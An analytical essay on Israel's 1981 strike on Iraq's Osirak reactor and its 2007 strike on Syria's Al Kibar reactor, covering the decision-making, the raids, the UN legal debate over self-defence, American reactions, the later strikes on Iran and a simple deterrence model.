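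Another objection was that even a perfect raid would only postpone the problem. Ezer Weizman, defence minister until that May, and Peres both held this view. Yadlin adds in his INSS essay that waiting might have brought a better solution, such as a change of regime or action by the great powers, and that an attack can make a government try harder to get a bomb. He thinks hindsight has proved the opponents wrong, partly because Saddam later used chemical weapons against his own people, though ministers in 1980 could not have known he would do so.

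Shamir, Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, were on the other side. Begin had taken over the defence ministry after Weizman resigned, and Ford thinks this reduced the dissent that ministers heard. Begin invoked the Holocaust to make his case. In a scene that Ramberg quotes from a popular book of 2004, he leaned over the table and swore that there would not be another Holocaust that century, and nobody dared to oppose him to his face. The wording may be embellished, but other accounts also describe the Holocaust as central to his thinking.

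Even so, Begin wanted more talks with the French and the Americans before acting. Then Israel's ambassador in Washington, Ephraim Evron, told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the cabinet to agree in principle to destroy the reactor. Evron's figure was probably far too high. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) puts the 1980 French shipment at about 12 kilograms.

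Histories usually give the October vote as ten to six. Al Arabiya reports that only one minister held out, and that the head of Mossad was also opposed. The two counts may refer to different votes, since David Ivry, who commanded the air force, recalled that approval in principle came first and detailed discussions later. In January 1981 an internal intelligence committee concluded that sabotage, an alternative to a strike, was no longer delaying the programme enough, according to the Begin Center Diary (2013).

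### The December briefing and the silence after it

After Carter lost the November 1980 election, his White House became reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis "could not divine". The State Department let Lewis give one more briefing but told him to report on it only by letter. He saw Begin on 17 December.

Lewis read out the American assessment. The United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but the pace and scope of the programme exceeded Iraq's apparent needs, and Washington believed that Iraq wanted the option of building them later. The French technicians still around Baghdad could not get into the site, though they thought nobody had tampered with the uranium. Lewis also warned that "precipitate action" would badly set back the prospects for peace. He told Begin that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about the programme and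 differed only slightly on when Iraq could explode a device.

This assessment did not settle whether Israel had to act, because a government can want the option of a bomb for decades without building one. Six months later, Reagan's national security staff gave him a blunter version in a memo, *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Feith and Allen, 1981). They told him that Lewis had confirmed the American belief that Iraq was seeking a weapons option, but did not mention the lack of hard evidence.

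After the December meeting, Lewis asked for authority to update Begin every two or three months and urged that someone brief the new administration carefully. Neither happened. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that he contacted Reagan's transition team himself, but the incoming officials either lost his reports or dismissed them. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, Iraq's nuclear programme was not on Reagan's agenda, and the transition team for arms control wanted a clean break with Carter's policies on nuclear proliferation. Begin did not press for another meeting.

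The first of these essays suggests that Begin probably read the silence as consent. That is possible, since he thought the new administration was sympathetic. But he gave Washington no notice of the raid, which is odd if he believed he had its approval. He may also have had a simpler reason to give up on diplomacy. According to Ford's chronology, Haig visited Israel in April 1981 and told Begin and Shamir that the United States had been unable to stop or delay the French and Italian work. Lewis wrote only that the lapse in the talks "may have contributed" to the decision.

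### The window before the reactor went hot

The technicians returned early in 1981, which raised the prospect of a start-up in July or September, the dates Israel later gave. Lewis understood that American experts also thought Osirak was essentially ready and needed only its remaining fuel. He therefore thought Begin's claim of a "very narrow window" was credible if one accepted Begin's premise that Iraq would be able to make nuclear weapons within one to three years and that this was an unacceptable risk to Israel.

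Yadlin's point that an attack is most feasible when it is least legitimate closely fits the spring of 1981. Inspectors had visited Iraq in January and found no breach, and Iraq's only bomb material was fuel that France had supplied openly.

The date of the reactor's start-up also mattered more than the date of the first bomb. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) notes that estimates of the time Iraq needed to build a bomb ranged from one or two years to between five and ten. Even a minister who believed the longest estimate faced losing the chance of a clean strike when the reactor started up that summer.

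The deadline was less firm than Begin suggested. French technicians later said they had not expected to start the reactor until the end of 1981. The Israeli government also claimed that fallout from a later attack would have hurt tens of thousands of people in Baghdad. Warren Donnelly of the US Congressional Research Service judged this very unlikely with conventional bombs, although people at the site might be exposed. If he was right, Israel could have struck after start-up without causing a catastrophe in Baghdad, 17 kilometres away, though the attack would have done Israel more political damage.

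### Was Begin's premise right?

Begin's case for attacking Osirak assumed that Saddam wanted a bomb and that the reactor would soon help him make one. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger than for the second.

Thatcher's 10 Downing Street letter, which rejected Israel's claim that Saddam was a threat, wrongly said he had consistently called the programme peaceful. In September 1975, as vice-president, he publicly called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build an atomic weapon in December 1979. According to Ramberg, records captured after 2003 show him telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Begin was therefore close to the truth about what Saddam wanted, although the public evidence he offered was false.

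Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. It used ordinary water, which absorbs neutrons and leaves relatively few to turn uranium into plutonium. To make more plutonium, the Iraqis could have put 15 to 20 pieces of natural uranium into the core and surrounded it with a blanket of uranium. Reiter collected the competing estimates of how much plutonium this might yield. The last column below divides 5 kilograms, the amount needed for the most advanced compact bomb, by each estimate.

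| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq's own programme, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq's first bomb would probably have needed more than 5 kilograms of plutonium, and its engineers would still have had to design and build it. The most sceptical of these estimates came from the Congressional Research Service, which thought that under the most likely circumstances Iraq would need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. The Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi later disclosed that the reactor had flawed aluminium pipes that would have cost about $25 million to repair. Saddam had also arrested two of the programme's senior scientists in 1979 and 1980.

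Hiding the work would have been harder still. Operators would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times for a single bomb. The reactor would also have burned more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have noticed and stopped deliveries. Imad Khadduri, another of the Iraqi scientists, called the idea of making plutonium there "delusional".

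Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought the safeguards could fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after the Iranian attack, and a wartime blackout, such as the one Iraq imposed in January 1981, could have blinded the cameras. Reiter replies that French technicians stayed on the site in 1980 and had access to the fuel. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's December briefing that the French had no access at the time. So it seems neither inspectors nor French staff could check what was happening for part of that winter. The gap did limited harm, because a reactor that had never run contained no plutonium to steal, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But it gave Begin an example of how quickly Iraq could shut outsiders out.

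Reiter thinks French policy might also have changed without the raid. François Mitterrand, who was friendlier to Israel, became president in May 1981, and by December France was insisting that any rebuilt reactor use Caramel fuel. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Mitterrand, who had assured Peres he would remove the reactor's military potential, decided in his first weeks in office that France's contract with Iraq bound him.

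Iraq could have built a bomb within one to three years only if the higher estimates of output were right and it either escaped detection or carried on despite it. Lewis's conditional judgement holds up well. The window was real for someone who accepted the premise, which was a worst case.

### Did the election set the date?

Israel was due to hold an election on 30 June 1981, and Begin's Likud party trailed Peres's Labor for much of the spring. Inflation had passed 120% in 1980. Ford concludes that Israel chose the timing of the raid primarily for domestic political reasons.

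Critics accused Begin of bombing the reactor to win votes, but the timing suggests that this was not his main reason. The cabinet approved the raid in principle in October 1980, when the next election was not due for more than a year. Begin then set a date in May 1981 but postponed the raid after Peres urged him to wait for Mitterrand. If Begin had cared only about votes, he could have kept the May date, although a raid in June was closer to polling day.

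*Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* offers a more convincing link. Begin expected to lose, and he doubted that a Labor government would be tough enough to strike before Iraq had a bomb. If he believed that, polling day was a second deadline, within days of the reactor's earlier possible start-up date in July. Waiting for the result would have meant gambling that the reactor would start in September instead, and that either he or Peres would then act in time.

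Lewis thought electoral considerations were "not totally absent", but he gave more weight to Israel's wish to show Syria what might happen if it did not withdraw the anti-aircraft missiles it had placed in Lebanon that spring. The election, which Likud later won by one seat, probably influenced the week of the attack much more than the decision to attack.

### The raid

The air force had the right aircraft partly by luck. The United States had built a batch of F-16 fighters for Iran, cancelled the sale after the 1979 revolution and offered them to Israel earlier than planned. The F-16s could reach Baghdad and return without refuelling. Planners had considered a ground raid but judged it too complicated. The failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980 strengthened their doubts. They chose unguided bombs over precision weapons to keep the mission simple. They calculated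 that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor, and that sixteen well-aimed bombs would give them a 99% chance of success.

Eight F-16s, each with two 2,000-pound bombs, left Etzion air base in Sinai at 3:55 p.m. on Sunday 7 June. Six F-15s escorted them across about 1,000 kilometres of Jordanian, Saudi and Iraqi airspace, The Jerusalem Post reports. King Hussein of Jordan saw the jets pass over his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba and sent Iraq a warning, which never reached anyone in authority. Most of Begin's ministers did not learn of the operation until 5 p.m., according to Kroeger, when the pilots were about half an hour from the target.

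The F-16s flew about 150 feet above the desert. Near the reactor they climbed to 5,000 feet, dived at 35 degrees and released their bombs at 3,500 feet. The lead pilot, Zeev Raz, missed his last landmark, an island submerged by recent rain, and had to circle back. His wingman, Amos Yadlin, who later became intelligence chief, therefore dropped the first bombs. The attack lasted 80 seconds, and 14 of the 16 bombs hit inside the dome. The Iraqi gunners were eating supper with their radars switched off. All the Israeli aircraft returned after a flight of three hours and ten minutes. The smaller French reactor and the Italian laboratory were undamaged.

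Israel had picked a Sunday because it assumed the foreign experts would be off for the Christian day of rest. Its announcement the next day said that the assumption had "proved to have been correct" and that no foreign expert had been hurt. The technicians actually took Friday off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and most were safe only because they had already left work. Damien Chaussepied, a French engineer in his mid-twenties, was still there and died in the bombing. Daragahi puts the Iraqi dead at ten soldiers or more, while other counts range from none to ten. Iraqi gunners killed some of their own side by firing too low. Yadlin's 2018 essay describes the raids on Iraq and Syria as "without casualties", but in Iraq only the Israelis had none.

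## Claiming a strike or staying silent: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Yadlin writes in his INSS essay that Begin's government had planned not to take responsibility for the 1981 strike in Iraq, but that Begin went public anyway, apparently because of the coming election. Israel said nothing after bombing Syria's reactor at Al Kibar in 2007, and it did not officially admit the raid for more than ten years.

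A government that claims a strike can use it as a warning. Other states learn who attacked and why, and they have more reason to believe the next threat. But a public claim humiliates the victim in front of its own people, which gives it a reason to retaliate. The claim also forces other governments to take a position and makes it easier for the victim to demand compensation. A government that stays silent gives up most of the public warning, but it lets the victim play down the attack.

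A government that will not admit to an attack also can hardly argue that it was lawful, and the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. Israel claimed the Osirak raid, so it had to defend it before the Council, which debated the raid in nine meetings between 12 and 19 June 1981. Nearly all of the more than 50 speakers spoke against Israel.

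### The self-defence argument

Article 2(4) of the Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Iraq had not attacked Israel that June, so Israel had to show either that a war was already under way or that the right of self-defence begins before the enemy strikes. Its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued both. His closing speech in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), together with Israel's other statements, amounts to five claims:

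1. Iraq was already at war with Israel.
2. Iraq meant to use Osirak to make nuclear weapons, and inspections would not stop it.
3. Iraq would use those weapons to destroy Israel.
4. Israel had tried diplomacy without success.
5. In the nuclear age, a state does not have to wait for the first blow.

On the state of war, Blum pointed out that Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973 and had refused even to sign an armistice. The British minister Douglas Hurd replied, in a written answer to Parliament printed in Hansard (1981), that Iraq had not engaged in active hostilities with Israel since 1973 and that a formal state of war could not justify an unprovoked attack after so many years. Lebanon's delegate added that Israel regularly attacked his country even though it had signed an armistice in 1949.

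Blum's evidence about Iraq's intentions was mostly a list of questions. He asked why Iraq had first tried to buy a 500-megawatt reactor suited to making plutonium, why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when it could have had Caramel, and why it was buying natural uranium on four continents before it had a power station that could use it. He complained that Iraq's delegate had not answered. These were good questions, and records captured after 2003 suggest he was right that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons.

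Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the same meeting that the reactor might make as much plutonium as Israel estimated, but that an inspector would notice the uranium blanket this required just by looking. Eklund also explained that the secret underground laboratory Begin said Israel had destroyed was a vault for the machinery that moved the control rods, and that the inspectors knew it well. A thick concrete slab and a steel plate shielded the vault from the reactor's radiation, so nobody could have produced plutonium there.

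Blum replied that inspectors came to such a reactor only three or four times a year, gave several days' notice and saw only what a government had declared. Iraq could also reject individual inspectors, and he said that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited since 1976. Most of this was true of the safeguards system in general. It showed that Iraq might be able to cheat, but not that it had cheated or was about to.

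In the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, said Israel was claiming that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and then use it, and was concluding that Israel could therefore strike at once. Dorr thought many people would find it improbable that Iraq would use the bomb, since it would also kill Arabs, as the French ambassador had pointed out in 1980. But his main objection was that, even if both predictions were correct, Israel's conclusion relied on an "impossibly wide" idea of self-defence, because any state could use it against any future danger it believed in.

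### The *Caroline* test

Lawyers have a much older standard for striking first. In 1837 a British force crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that such an act is self-defence only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation".

In the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's delegate, Olara Otunnu, argued that the Osirak raid failed this test because Israel had had time to deliberate. Begin and his air force commander had both said that months of planning and rehearsal preceded the raid. Britain's ambassador, Anthony Parsons, agreed that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity". Because armies rehearse for emergencies that may never come, the timing of the decision is stronger evidence than the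 rehearsals. Ministers approved the raid in principle in October 1980 and then waited almost eight months, during which nothing suggested that Iraq was preparing to attack.

Blum did not claim that Israel had met the test. He called it absurd to apply a rule from the age of wooden ships to a state that faced nuclear destruction and might not survive the first blow. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a defender wait for that blow.

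An Iraqi delegate then read out the whole passage. Blum had cut Waldock's conditions that the UN had failed to act adequately and that an attack had become "manifestly imminent". He had also left out the next sentence, which tied the right to "the strict doctrine of the Caroline". Waldock was therefore defending pre-emption rather than prevention. Another of Blum's authorities, the American judge Stephen Schwebel, had argued only against ruling out anticipatory self-defence "whatever the circumstances".

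Blum had a point about technology. Nobody can stop a nuclear missile once it is in the air, and some lawyers have since relaxed the test for imminence to allow for this. In their version, an attack counts as imminent if the enemy is committed to it and the defender is at the last point where it can still prevent it. Begin's argument about the reactor starting up sounds similar, but the summer of 1981 was the last chance to bomb the reactor without spreading radioactive material. Iraq would still have been years from using a weapon, and Israel could have acted at any point in those years.

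The United States condemned the raid on narrower grounds than most. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. She did not say that a state must wait for an armed attack, so she left open whether a preventive strike could be lawful after diplomacy had failed. Israeli officials insisted that it had failed, and according to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* (1981), Israel had tried every diplomatic avenue open to it. Israel had certainly lobbied the French, Italian, West German and American governments, but Japan's delegate said that it should also have taken its suspicions to the IAEA.

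Many speakers worried less about Iraq than about who would be next. Dorr counted at least three occasions since 1945 when a state must have been tempted to destroy a rival's nuclear programme but had held back. Like Thatcher, he pointed out that the same reasoning would let Iraq strike Israel, and admitted that this was "not easy to refute". Yemen's delegate coined the policy's name, or at least used it very early. He warned on 16 June, in the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), that "the Begin doctrine" would let any country attack any other and call it self-defence.

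### Resolution 487

The Council voted unanimously on 19 June. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981) has these main terms:

- It strongly condemns the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.
- It calls on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof".
- It describes the attack as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.
- It recognises the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programmes.
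- It calls on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently.
- It considers Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, "responsibility for which has been acknowledged by Israel".

The last of these shows a drawback that publicly claiming a strike can have, since the Council based Iraq's right to redress partly on Israel's own admission. The clause about threats matters most for the Begin Doctrine, because Israel had promised to bomb other reactors too and the Council told it to withdraw that promise.

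The resolution has no means of enforcement. Uganda had wanted the Council to call the raid an act of aggression and to use Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows sanctions, but the text does neither. Washington had settled this well before the vote. In the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (1981), the ambassador, Ephraim Evron, reports that Haig told him on 10 June that the United States would veto any call for sanctions but would support a condemnation worded like its own. Iraq's foreign minister complained afterwards that the American veto had forced the Council into half-measures, and predicted that this would encourage Israel to attack again.

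Blum said that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves". Israel has never paid Iraq compensation or opened Dimona to inspectors. Dorr had told the Council beforehand that redress was unlikely, though he supported it in principle.

### Ten weeks without aircraft

The United States was the only government that could seriously hurt Israel, because it supplied the aircraft. American law and a bilateral agreement allowed Israel to use them only for defence. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a harsh response. Ben-Zur (1981), in *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office*, passed on a second-hand account of a Pentagon paper that listed Weinberger's options, which included cutting economic aid, halting arms sales, demanding international oversight of Dimona and compensating Iraq. The paper reportedly also contained advice that, if a struggle with Israel was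 unavoidable, the best time for it was the president's first year.

At the National Security Council, Weinberger demanded an end to all military aid. Haig and the national security adviser, Richard Allen, opposed him, and they compromised on suspending delivery of four F-16s. Haig told Evron that a personal message from President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had influenced the decision. Sadat had good reason to be angry, since Begin had met him three days before the raid without mentioning it. An Egyptian diplomat in Baghdad said that Sadat had insisted on the suspension, according to the *Cable from Indian Embassy Baghdad to Foreign Ministry in Delhi* (1981).

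The four aircraft were due to leave on 12 June, according to JTA's *Pundits Ponder Next Move by Reagan Administration*. Haig's letter to Congress said only that a "substantial violation" of the arms agreement "may have occurred". The penalty was small. JTA's *Reagan Postpones for an Indefinite Period Any Decision to Resume Delivery* reported that by July Israel already had 53 of the 75 F-16s it had ordered.

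The delay in delivering the aircraft would have been shorter still if Israel had not bombed Beirut. Reagan was expected to release them on 17 July, but that day Israel struck Palestinian positions in the city, and Lebanese officials said that 300 civilians died. According to JTA's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s*, Haig said that the review of the raid on Iraq was largely complete and that Reagan was now holding the aircraft back because of Lebanon. As more deliveries fell due, the number of aircraft withheld grew to 14 F-16s and two F-15s.

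Reagan lifted the suspension in mid-August, a little under ten weeks after it began, though only about the first five weeks were a punishment for Osirak. The administration never decided whether Israel had broken the agreement. "It wasn't necessary to make a legal judgment," Haig told reporters, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*. He also said Washington had neither sought nor received a promise that Israel would keep to the agreement in future, according to JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes*. Both of the delayed F-15s soon landed in Israel. The F-16s were delayed a little longer because the US Air Force had grounded the type after a crash in Utah, according to JTA's *Three F-15s Arrive in Israel*.

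Begin resented even this, and told the American ambassador that December that Washington had "punished" Israel three times in six months and that Israel was not a vassal state (Begin, 1981, *Statement by Prime Minister Begin on US Measures Against Israel*). Still, any Israeli planner looking back at 1981 would have concluded that Israel could claim a strike without serious consequences. The condemnation was unanimous, but the only material penalty was the late delivery of a few aircraft. The risk of retaliation had also been low, because Iraq had no missiles that could reach Israel and was busy fighting Iran.

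### How Israel found Al Kibar

Attacking Syria in 2007 was politically more dangerous than attacking Iraq in 1981, though easier for the pilots. The Syrian site was also a better-kept secret. In spring 2004 American intelligence noticed frequent communications between North Korea and a place in the Syrian desert called al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, and Israel's Unit 8200 put the site on a watch list. American satellites had already photographed the building there, but the images showed nothing unusual because the Syrians had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof.

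The published accounts conflict in places. Hans Rühle, a former planning chief at the German defence ministry, wrote in 2009 that the Syrians had banned telephones and radios from the site and used messengers, which is hard to reconcile with the intercepted calls. Accounts also differ on how Israel got its best evidence. All agree that Mossad copied files from a Syrian official's computer, but some place this in a London hotel in late 2006 and others in Vienna in early 2007.

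Photographs in the files, taken inside the building, showed a gas-graphite reactor of the kind North Korea had used at Yongbyon to make plutonium for its bombs. Iraq had wanted the same type before it settled for Osirak. In one picture Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, stood beside Chon Chibu, a North Korean nuclear official from Yongbyon. Rühle and some Israeli sources have said Iran paid for the project, but nobody has published proof.

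Prime Minister Ehud Olmert shared the evidence with Washington in the spring of 2007, and that July he asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that American analysts were highly confident that the site was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for separating plutonium or any work on a bomb. After the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, he was unwilling to attack another country without stronger evidence of a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but none of Bush's other senior advisers supported it.

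Olmert told Bush he found this answer disturbing. Going public first would have given Assad time to start the reactor or surround it with civilians, and, as in 1981, any strike had to come before start-up. According to Bush, Olmert did not ask for permission to attack and Bush did not give it.

### The raid and the silence

Israeli officials were more worried about what would happen after the raid than about the raid itself. Yadlin recalls that Syria was ready for war on the shared border and had missiles and chemical weapons. It had also gained confidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon, which many Arabs saw as a victory for its ally Hezbollah. CIA director Michael Hayden feared that an attack would start a full-scale war. Mossad chief Meir Dagan thought that Assad would not react if Israel kept quiet and spared him public humiliation.

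Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, as many as eight Israeli F-15s and F-16s destroyed the reactor. They bombed a radar site on the way, and Israeli electronic warfare reportedly fed the Syrian air defences a false picture of the sky. On the way home, the aircraft dropped empty fuel tanks in southern Turkey. Olmert telephoned the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further action, and that Olmert would not draw attention to the raid if Assad didn't.

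Assad accepted the offer. Syria's news agency reported only that air defences had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions without causing damage. On 30 September the vice-president said Israel had hit a research centre for dry lands, but the centre denied this. The next day Assad described the target as an empty, unfinished military building. Syrian crews meanwhile demolished what was left and buried the site.

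Israel did not officially admit the 2007 strike, but it soon became public. CNN reported a raid within days, and by mid-October *The New York Times* had named the target as a reactor built with North Korean help. Israel's military censor stopped local newspapers from doing their own reporting, but the opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on television on 19 September that he had supported the operation. Yadlin told a parliamentary committee that Israel had regained its deterrent capability. An official admission would have been the thing most likely to push Assad to retaliate. Even without it, governments that might be planning their own reactors could learn from the newspapers what Israel had done.

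Assad did not retaliate, as Dagan had predicted, but this does not prove that Israel's silence was the reason. Assad expected to lose a war and might have avoided one even if Israel had claimed the strike. Silence made it easier for him to hold back because he did not have to explain to Syrians why he was doing nothing.

### The disclosure and the inspectors

On 24 April 2008 the CIA showed Congress and the press a video with photographs from inside the reactor. American officials said the reactor was not designed to generate electricity and was unsuitable for research. They said they had waited more than seven months partly because they feared that publicity would push Syria into retaliating. They hoped that disclosure would now put pressure on North Korea, which was negotiating over its own nuclear programme.

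Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general at the time, was angry with Syria for not declaring the reactor, with the United States and Israel for keeping the evidence from his inspectors, and with Israel for bombing the building before they could look at it. Syria let the inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council, which took no action.

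The inspectors needed almost four years to establish what Israel had known before the raid. The raid and the Syrian clean-up partly caused the delay, but Syria had also hidden the reactor from them for years before that. More evidence came out after Assad fell in December 2024. In 2025 the IAEA reported uranium particles at another site thought to be connected with the reactor. In 2026 it emerged that Syria still held 27 tons of associated nuclear material, which the United States, Israel and the new Syrian government negotiated to remove.

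Israel formally admitted the 2007 raid on 21 March 2018, shortly before Olmert published his memoirs. Assad was by then in the seventh year of a civil war, and Israeli aircraft were regularly bombing targets in Syria, so the danger that had justified the silence was gone. The admission was still useful as a warning, which ministers made clear was meant for Iran. Gadi Eisenkot, then chief of staff, said the message of the 2007 raid was that Israel would not accept a capability that threatened its existence.

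### Why was the reaction so different?

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's position | Claimed the raid the next day | Said nothing officially until 2018 |
| The victim's position | Complained to the Security Council | Denied that the target was nuclear |
| The reactor | Declared and under safeguards | Secret and in breach of safeguards |
| Supplier | France | North Korea |
| Warning to Washington | None of the raid itself | Months of consultation |
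| Security Council | Unanimous condemnation | No resolution |
| American penalty | Aircraft deliveries suspended | None |

Yadlin calls the foreign response in 2007 "supportive" and gives four main reasons: the North Korean connection, Syria's concealment of the reactor from the IAEA, the information Israel gave its allies, and Israel's refusal to claim responsibility. He helped run the operation, so he has an interest in presenting the silence as wise. Comparing the 1981 and 2007 strikes also cannot show how much each reason mattered, because nearly everything differed between them, though the order of events gives some indication.

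The North Korean connection and the breach of safeguards may explain why the calm lasted, but they cannot explain the first few days, when most governments did not know about either. By the time the CIA published its photographs, anyone who wanted to condemn Israel had to defend a secret reactor that North Korea had helped to build. North Korea was one of the few governments to protest in September 2007.

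Israel's consultation with Washington explains the American response in 2007 fairly well. Washington had examined the evidence for months and refused to act on it, so it could hardly claim surprise when Israel did. In 1981 Haig and his colleagues learned of the raid only after it had happened. But consultation does not explain why Arab governments stayed silent in 2007. Some of them disliked Assad's alliance with Iran and suspected him of involvement in the 2005 murder of Rafik Hariri, the former Lebanese prime minister, whereas in 1981 most had supported Iraq.

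The most important difference was probably how the attacked state responded. Iraq complained to the UN Security Council the day after the 1981 raid, and could cite its clean inspection record and the death of a French engineer. Syria sent the UN a letter about a violation of its airspace but did not ask for a meeting, where other members would have asked what Israel had bombed. Deniability worked in 2007 because both governments wanted it. Israel could not have achieved it in 1981 by staying silent, because the Osirak reactor's existence was no secret and Iraq had good reason to show journalists the ruins.

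### The same test and the attacks on Iran

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were too large to deny. Israel announced the first within hours on 13 June 2025, and its legal case used two of Blum's arguments, with stronger facts to support them. Iran had fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024, and it armed groups that had been fighting Israel, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis of Yemen. Hurd's answer, that there had been no hostilities for years, did not apply to Iran. Iran was also much closer to a bomb than Iraq had ever been. Netanyahu said it had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within a year, perhaps within months.

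Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, examined this claim on the blog *EJIL: Talk!* as the attack began. He argued that even under the relaxed version of imminence, which lets a state act at the last opportunity to stop an attack, Israel would have to show that Iran had committed itself to using a nuclear weapon once it had one. He saw little evidence of that. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Milanovic concluded that the attack was illegal unless Israel produced much better evidence. The argument that Israel and Iran were already at war is harder to dismiss, but direct fire between them had stopped more than seven months earlier, and lawyers disagree about how much of what the Houthis and Hezbollah did is attributable to Iran.

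Western governments mostly avoided the question. On 16 June the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and did not mention the *Caroline* test. Four of the seven, the United States, Britain, France and Japan, had voted for Resolution 487. Russia and China condemned the attack, but the Council passed no resolution against it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning defence of an ally. That argument depends on whether Israel's own claim of self-defence is valid.

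This reaction is a useful check on Yadlin's explanation, because Israel had claimed the attack at once and its allies were still far milder than in 1981. Silence was evidently not necessary for a milder reaction. Iran did resemble Syria in its safeguards record. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, the day before the attack. Western governments seem to judge a preventive strike largely by the target's record, though that record is not a condition of self-defence under either version of the test.

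The legal case for the war that began on 28 February 2026 was weaker in one way, because self-defence permits only the force needed to stop an attack, and Netanyahu's stated aim of removing the threat "posed by the terrorist regime" went well beyond that. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did try to show that an attack was imminent. He said Washington knew that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, so the United States had to act first. By that reasoning, a state could make its own self-defence necessary by letting an ally start the fighting. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

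Later that year, Israel Katz said that Israel would act on clear intelligence about Iranian intentions. His statement is closer to Webster's rule than anything Begin said in 1981, but it would satisfy the rule only if the intelligence showed that an attack was about to begin, not merely that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

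## Whether the threat keeps governments from starting a programme

When Begin promised in 1981 that every later prime minister would act as he had, he was also warning governments that had not yet started a nuclear programme. If the warning deters them from starting one, Israel does not need to carry out an air strike.

A government that might want a bomb has three options. It can abstain. It can build openly, as Iraq did at Osirak, by buying a declared plant from a foreign supplier and perhaps misusing it later. Or it can build in secret, using front companies, disguised buildings and fewer foreign experts, which costs more and fails more often. Its best choice depends on five quantities:

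- V, the value of a bomb to the government
- C, the cost of the programme
- D, the damage a strike would do, on top of the loss of the programme
- p, the chance that the threatening state detects the programme
- q, the chance that it strikes once it has detected one

The chance of a strike is pq. A government that suffers one has spent C, bears the damage D and gets no bomb, so building openly is worth (1 − pq)V − C − pqD. For a secret programme, (1 − pq)V must also be multiplied by the chance that the programme succeeds if nobody attacks it.

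### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Let D be 30 and q be 0.8, so that Israel strikes four out of five programmes it finds.

| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a strike (pq) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Chance of success if not struck | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of a bomb | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Payoff | 0.28V − 41.6 | 0.38V − 37.2 |

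Abstaining is worth zero. In this example, building in secret is always better than building openly, but it is better than abstaining only if V, the value a government places on a bomb, is above about 98. So governments with V below about 98 abstain, and the rest build in secret. Without any threat, building openly would be worth V − 20, so every government with V above 20 would build openly.

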